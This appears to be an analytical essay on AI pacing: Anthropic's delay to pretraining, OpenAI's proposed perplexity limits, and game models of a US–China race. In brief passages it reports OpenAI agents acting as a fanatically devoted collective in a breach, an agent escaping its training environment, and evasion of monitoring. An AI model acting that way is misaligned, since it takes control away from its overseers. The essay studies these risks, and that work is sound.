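On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. By his account, no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. He said Anthropic would extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

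At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects from the teams that advance its models, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, the company also committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI.

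#### What the delay would achieve

Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the 42-day delay into their model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the median result, dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later, about 5 to 7 per cent of the original delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

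The delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic continued its research. While the large training run is on hold, researchers can keep finding better methods, and the run that starts in January can use what they found in December.

The 14-day wait is a third as long, but Lifland expects it to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about 2 weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. The wait applies to every new model, so it slows each round of AI helping to build better AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock say the delay is modest because research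 continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

All these figures come from a model, and nobody has observed any of them. Two analyses that use the same group's model share its assumptions, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Its estimate therefore comes from people who wanted much more than Anthropic offered, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

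The estimate also leaves out Amodei's stated reason for the delay. Suppose Anthropic's engineers use those six weeks to fix a security flaw that a foreign government would have used to steal the next model. The delay would then have reduced the risk considerably, even if dangerous capabilities arrived on nearly the same day as they would have without it.

#### An unpredicted choice with a predicted outcome

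Someone who knew only that Anthropic had close rivals and had just sold shares to the public would probably have expected it to train its next model on schedule, but Anthropic delayed the training. A structural claim also implies that one developer's restraint does little to change when dangerous AI arrives, and a shift of 2 to 3 days is very little. The delay therefore seems to be a case where structural claims failed to predict a developer's choice but correctly predicted that it would have little effect.

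It is an imperfect example, though. A structural claim predicts that restraint by one developer will achieve little because other developers will take its place. In Lifland's account, the effect is small mainly because the same developer continues its research. Even a company with no rivals might lose only a few days by postponing one training run while its researchers kept working. To test the structural claim, the modellers would have to simulate a halt to all of Anthropic's capability research and see how far other developers made up for it. The Pentagon dispute fits the claim more closely, since other suppliers did step in.

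Competition may explain the form of the delay better than the decision to delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and compared it with the gap of a few months between American companies. A structural theorist could reasonably have predicted that competition would limit the choices of a leading developer that slowed down alone, so that it would slow down by less than its lead and keep its research going. Nobody seems to have published this prediction beforehand, but events in 2027 could still count against it. If Anthropic extended the delay until rivals had overtaken it, the supposed limit would look much weaker.

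The delay also counts against the strict prisoner's dilemma, in which continuing is always the better move. Anthropic's leaders did not think continuing was better, at least when the alternative was a short delay.

#### Why Anthropic did it

A change in Amodei's beliefs would explain the timing. In the September essay, he wrote that he had become convinced developers must slow down because AI was speeding up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective in the Hugging Face incident. Competition had not eased over the summer, so it can't explain Anthropic's change of position.

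But OpenAI had slowed down too, under Sam Altman, a chief executive few people would call overly cautious. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its own training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". That two developers with different leaders slowed down within a few months of each other suggests a shared cause, and the alarming incidents of that summer and autumn are the obvious candidate. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

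OpenAI paused after its own systems had misbehaved, much as Uber turned Volvo's automatic braking back on after a death, while Anthropic says it acted without such an incident prompting it. Any comparison on this point has to rely heavily on what each company says about itself.

The commercial explanation is that caution is profitable. Discussing the September essay, Trent (2026) argued in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier sounds like statesmanship but protects the companies already in front. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, although investors are supposed to punish a company that slows down. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, so one day's rise is weak evidence, and shareholders may have been reacting to something else. They may also have reasoned, as Lifland did, that the delay would cost almost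 nothing.

That last possibility weakens the evidence that Anthropic acted on principle. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and a company doesn't need strong convictions to make a small sacrifice that improves its reputation. Moving more than 100 engineers away from capability work for any length of time would be a larger sacrifice, so it is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say.

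In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that an earlier Anthropic call for a coordinated slowdown was not genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The November delay is some evidence against that, but a long delay, or one that stopped research, would have been stronger evidence.

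The pause could also have been routine. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and be using its computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false public claim would be so serious that someone inside the company would report it.

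Outsiders could settle much of this if they knew whether Anthropic had planned a November start before it decided on the delay, and what it did with the computing power it had set aside. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Amodei says their purpose includes verifying promises about pacing. After Anthropic made some earlier, temporary changes to its pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that those were a good first step, but that the field needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

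### Proposals for shared limits

On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI proposed that developers accept shared limits. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind, so here a developer is itself making the structural claim about competition. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it.

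OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, the quantity that Pachocki had published. A language model reads a text and, before each token (a word or part of a word), gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, then over a text of N tokens its loss and its perplexity are

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) and perplexity = e^L

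Suppose a text has two tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen each token from four equally likely options. Better models give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next, so they have lower perplexity. A limit would forbid developers to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

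Kaplan welcomed the proposal and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The details are in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal capability scale and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

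A developer could also make its loss look worse without making its model weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Kaplan also worries that if a rule restrains only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to do things their makers don't want. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

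Besides loss, Kaplan would measure how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

This last objection is itself a structural prediction, because it depends on developers in general, not a particular company, looking for whatever advantage a rule leaves open. OpenAI's history gives it some support. Mowshowitz reads the published graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time would have come from later stages of training. If developers could improve that much without lowering their loss, a rule against lowering it would not stop them from improving.

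In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect that companies under such a limit would keep discovering better training methods and store them up. If someone then leaked or stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, progress could jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit. Companies could also cheat. In one absurd example, a model that could never output the letter Z would assign zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite, however capable it was. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply, because a delay is useful even if some of it is lost later, and people can improve a flawed standard.

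The published evidence doesn't show that each company favours the measure on which it does best. OpenAI's pretraining had recently improved very quickly, so a limit on perplexity would have restrained OpenAI as well as its rivals. Kaplan's figures come from Anthropic's own scale, which outsiders can't check, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, accepts the general point that much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. A company might still find it convenient to propose a common limit that nobody has yet defined, because it can appear willing to stop without having to. This suspicion applies less to the loss curves both companies published, because their competitors can already use them.

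Outsiders may be able to check Kaplan's prediction. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report how it divides its computing power, and wrote that it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on pacing. Suppose several developers published such figures before and after they accepted a limit on perplexity. If Kaplan is right, the share of computing power going to reinforcement learning should rise at most of them, whoever runs them. If it rose at only one, the cause would more likely be something specific to that company.

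## What structural claims predict about governments

Since no authority above the United States and China could make a shared limit on AI binding, many writers conclude that the two countries will race to build the most advanced AI, whoever governs them. The argument runs as follows:

1. The first state to build very advanced AI will gain a large advantage over its rival.
2. Under anarchy, neither state can be sure that the other will keep a promise to hold back.
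3. A state that held back while its rival went ahead would put its own security at risk.
4. Both states will therefore race.

This supports a prediction that both governments will compete to gain or keep a lead. It leaves open how they will do so, which depends on each government's choices. A government could subsidise its companies, take them over, restrict exports, steal a rival's models, sabotage its data centres, or negotiate limits while preparing for the talks to fail.

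The general prediction has held up well. American governments of both parties have restricted chip exports to China, and China has promised its own AI industry more support. But it was a safe prediction, since the two countries already competed over trade, arms and influence. Anarchy also can't be the whole explanation, because Britain is in the same anarchic system and does not treat American AI as a threat to its survival. Waltz might answer that Britain is too weak to be in a similar position, and others might answer that Britain trusts the United States. Both answers add a cause besides anarchy, and trust depends partly on the particular governments involved.

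### Two game models from RAND

Researchers at RAND have modeled the argument mathematically at least twice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and a faster pace that gives less attention to risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks.

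The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates changes its expected payoff by

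(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c

If its rival accelerates, both countries pay c anyway. Accelerating then gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is always positive.

Suppose, using invented figures, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The first term is then 16. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by accelerating. If c is 20, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other's choice, so either joint restraint or a race would be stable.

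Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and ordinary AI progress pays something in the meantime. Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C what each country earns per round if both are careful, and F what a country earns if it accelerates alone. If each country has to commit to one pace until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

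((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

With the invented figures and c at 10, restraint has to yield 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and 6 more if the chance is 50 per cent. So where the single choice is a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer. It fails if accelerating alone yields more before AGI arrives, which many governments probably believe it does. Cooperation is more likely if countries can threaten to accelerate permanently after any breach, but the threat works only if they can detect breaches.

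*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the United States and China more hostile options. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but when the game is played once, both countries sabotage each other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and possible pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. The prospects improve only when Root includes risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on limiting the spread of AGI.

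Repetition can support cooperation in one model but increases instability in the other. Both models concern the same two countries under the same anarchy, so the difference comes from their assumptions about the available moves and payoffs. Anyone who claims that game theory predicts a race, or predicts sabotage, has already made such assumptions.

Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that the two governments have the same information and the same view of the risks, and that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI. The second assumption fits China better than the United States.

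### An argument that the premises favour restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates of a race assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, fairly rational and mainly concerned with survival (defensive realism).

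If superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the racing state to avoid that risk. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, which contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

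An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be especially dangerous to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that loss is, but argue that it is more likely if AI gives one state a decisive advantage. An advantage that large requires a sudden leap in capabilities, because other states could keep up with slow growth. A sudden leap would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

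They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, both states receive 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race, while a lone racer receives 2 and its rival nothing. (Their table swaps the last two figures, which would make holding back the best choice in every case, but the intended payoffs are clear from the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will is greater than one in nine. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough reason to hold back.

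This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the premises make a race inevitable, but it is much weaker as a forecast of cooperation, as another of their examples shows. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. They regard either result as the end of their state. If they care only about survival, they will build it. If they put the chance of China building it at 5 per cent, they will hold back. The prediction therefore depends on what a few American leaders believe about their counterparts in China.

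Katzke and Futerman also cite the game Intelligence Rising as evidence that states falling behind tend to attack, but the game's designers made it roughly zero-sum.

Researchers also disagree about verification. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors would see too many secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think a superintelligence project would stand out, because it would need the largest data centres. They concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change that.

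### A game with three possible results

A simpler game, again with invented figures, shows how much the outcome depends on the estimated danger. The United States and China each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. Each state that races adds an expected loss of c to both, because each hurried project raises the risk of disaster. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China restrains | China races |
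|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −1 − c, 4 − c |
| **The United States races** | 4 − c, −1 − c | 1 − 2c, 1 − 2c |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 4 − c by racing, so racing is better when c is below 1. If China races, the United States gets −1 − c by restraining itself and 1 − 2c by racing, so racing is better when c is below 2. China faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

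When c is below 1, racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does, so a forecaster can predict a race without knowing anything about either government. When c is above 2, restraint is the best choice and is just as easy to predict. Between 1 and 2, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and a forecaster can't tell from the payoffs alone which will happen.

What matters in the middle range is trust. If a state thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability q, restraint beats racing when

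q > 2 − c

When c is 1.1, a state holds back only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will too, but when c is 1.9, a 10 per cent chance is enough. A modest increase in the estimated danger can therefore promote cooperation as much as extensive diplomacy.

The model by Abraham and colleagues has no range in which restraint is always the better choice, because it assumes that both countries face the same danger whether one or both of them accelerate. A country whose rival is already racing therefore gains no safety by holding back. In the model used here, it gains some safety because one hurried project is less dangerous than two. This assumption fits better if the main danger is losing control of a system, since two laboratories create two chances of that, but the assumption by Abraham and colleagues fits better if the main danger is a war over who comes first, which one racer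 may be enough to cause.

### What each government believes

The chance c that a hurried project ends in disaster depends on the technology and the people building it, but nobody knows its value. Each of the two governments has to act on its own estimate of c, and those estimates may differ.

If American leaders believe that c is 0.5 and Chinese leaders believe it is 1.5, the United States will race. China, seeing this, will race too, although it would have preferred joint restraint. If Chinese leaders instead believe that c is 2.5, the United States will race alone. And if both governments believe that c is 1.5, but each thinks the other believes it is 0.5, both will race although neither wanted to. Each state's power and the anarchy between them are the same in all these cases.

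Whether a race that results from such beliefs is structural can depend on which of Fearon's two meanings of "systemic" we use. Suppose both governments reason carefully but reach different estimates because their leaders have different outlooks. The explanation is systemic under S1, which requires only that states be unitary and rational, but partly domestic under S2, which excludes every attribute of a state except its power.

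New evidence won't necessarily bring the two governments closer to restraint, because it can raise both the estimated danger and the estimated reward. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the capabilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos worried Chinese officials by showing how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks, but also prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

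In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability more than how quickly it approaches or what it would really do. The editors call this the gap between strategic reality and strategic perception. A state might attack because it feared that AGI would let a rival destroy its nuclear forces in one strike, even if no such strike were possible.

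James Fearon thinks it probably isn't. He argues in the same volume that AGI would not let anyone safely invade or coerce a well-prepared nuclear power, so the first state to build it would gain less than many people expect. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees, citing the history of war. Opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Every innovation also provokes countermeasures, as drones have in Ukraine. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a brilliant gamble, and it would still have been a gamble if an AGI had planned the attack.

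If Fearon and Weisiger are right, the difference between A and B in the RAND model is fairly small, and a race is easier to avoid. But the model predicts what governments will do from the advantage their leaders expect. Weisiger accepts this, writing that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Mueller advises the American government not to oversell AGI, and points out that companies looking for investors have good reason to oversell it and are more widely heard. So to predict whether a government will race, a forecaster would have to study that particular government, including what its leaders say in private, what they spend and whom they listen to.

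### Sabotage as a predicted policy

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argued that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They called this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, the methods they had in mind ranged from covertly degrading a rival's training runs to physically damaging its data centres.

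The claim predicts that a state that bids for dominance will be sabotaged, and also that fear of sabotage will deter every state from trying. If the second prediction is correct, we will never observe the sabotage described in the first. A long period without sabotage is therefore consistent with the claim, but also with the view that nobody was seriously planning sabotage.

Testing the claim requires specifying beforehand what counts as a bid. American companies have openly pursued superintelligence for years, with their government's encouragement. No attack of the kind Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe seems to have come to light by late 2026, though a successful covert one might not have. If the American effort counts as a bid, the lack of a known attack is some evidence against the claim. If it doesn't, because private companies are doing the work or because several are competing,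 the claim is still untested.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the newly published proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. The later RAND essay repeats one of their objections, that the threat isn't credible given what either country could do without nuclear weapons. Mueller's chapter adds that the American AI industry is large and spread out, so crippling it would take more than a few small physical attacks. Smaller attacks would be easier to hide and therefore harder to deter, but would achieve less.

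Mueller also describes a Chinese policy that the sabotage claim leaves out. Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they could, and then put it to better use. They might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Attacking American laboratories would then damage their own source of research. China could follow this policy while under all the pressure that structural theorists describe.

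The history of nuclear weapons gives a rough idea of how often states attack rivals' strategic projects. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. But the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, and it considered attacking China's in the early 1960s but decided against it. States have attacked the projects of much weaker countries more readily than those of great powers. The United States and China are closer in strength than Israel and Syria were, so the American decisions are the better guide, and they suggest that open attacks are unlikely. They tell us less about covert sabotage of software, which hardly existed at the time.

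Mueller remarks in a footnote that decisions to go to war may be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because they depend on many factors and there are few historical cases.

### An American "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US race to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. If the structural argument predicted a particular American policy, such a programme would be an obvious candidate. Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later that the idea had not yet influenced policy much.

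The comparison to the Manhattan Project became popular, but a government project to build AGI does not seem to have followed. President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The order told the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, which is some way from building AGI. Private companies still built the leading American models in late 2026, largely with investors' money. When the Pentagon wanted better terms from Anthropic, it punished the company as a supplier and did not take it over.

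A forecaster who predicted general competition in 2024 was right, but one who predicted a national AGI project has so far been wrong. The commission set no date, so a defender could say the forecast was wrong only about timing. But if the pressure to race is as strong as the argument assumes, it should have grown as the models improved.

Several causes inside the United States could explain the difference. Katzke and Futerman thought most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which did not require a crash programme. Mueller writes that the government has only limited influence over a powerful private sector. Neoclassical realists would see this as a gap between a country's wealth and what its government can use. The companies' success probably matters too, since a government has less reason to build something that investors are already paying for. Mueller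 describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled, so the same rivalry might lead to a different arrangement there.

### American chip controls

The United States first imposed broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. American policy has changed direction several times since then, although the balance of power between the two countries has shifted only gradually.

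In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier rules. In May it dropped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to much of the world. By August it was letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 there, for 25 per cent.

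Someone who predicted from rivalry alone that the controls would keep tightening would have been wrong about the direction of policy for most of that year. The usual explanations were domestic: Trump wanted a trade agreement, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard for the sales. Supporters of the sales also argued from rivalry, saying that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology if they could buy it and would turn to Chinese chips if they could not. Because the same rivalry can justify both selling and refusing to sell, it doesn't predict which one a government will choose.

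On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users. Exporters also need further licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The purpose is to stop Chinese developers from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to import.

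A structural explanation accounts quite well for the content of this rule. Renting chips in Malaysia lets a rival train models on American hardware, and members of Congress had seen the problem long before the rule. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill against it in 2025, which the House passed. The structural explanation accounts poorly for the rule's timing. Huang had resigned only the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026) connects the rule with his departure, and the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), treats the rule as a sign of the affair's influence on the administration.

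Officials also disagreed among themselves. ABC News reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump left that same day for Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

If Lutnick did wait for that reason, the delay came partly from China's power to retaliate, which is a fact about the relationship between the two states. It was also a choice, since another administration might have accepted the quarrel. The scandal is similarly hard to separate from the rivalry. The diversion became a scandal because of the rivalry, and few people in Washington would have cared if Megaspeed had sent the chips to Canada. The scandal then probably determined the month in which the government acted.

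### China's draft controls

A month earlier, on 16 October, China had proposed export controls of its own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft adds 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted. AI accounts for 23, solar power for 12 and biomedicine for 5. China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or vital infrastructure.

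China is now restricting AI exports, as the United States has done for years, which is what Waltz would expect of similarly placed states. Chinese analysts quoted in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, say China has more to protect now that it exports its own technology instead of depending on imports, which is close to a structural explanation. The 12 solar technologies fit this explanation because China dominates the solar industry, and controls on solar technology would probably do little to help it win an AI race.

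Other explanations refer more directly to the government's aims. The commerce ministry said it partly wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine management that targets no particular country. Governments often say this about export controls, and it may still be partly true. The timing also fits retaliation for American controls, which would be a response to another state's actions and not only to China's own position.

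The exemptions are harder to predict from rivalry. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover technology already released as open source. In July, Reuters had reported that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A forecaster who took that report and the logic of a race seriously might well have predicted much stricter rules.

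AsiaOne suggests that the draft lets companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek keep expanding abroad while the government watches transfers of sensitive technology more closely. In July, the Trivium China Podcast similarly described officials as trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security. A structural theorist can reasonably say that winning foreign users is another way to compete. But predicting the balance officials chose would have required knowing how much influence the companies had and how worried the security agencies were. The final rules may strike a different balance, since public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

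Both governments were also talking while they tightened their controls. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In the two-state game, talks are most useful when c lies between 1 and 2, because there each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. But neither arrangement limits how fast anyone builds AI, so even a government determined to race could have agreed to both. Letting inspectors into each other's largest data centres would be much better evidence that the two countries see joint restraint as worth having.
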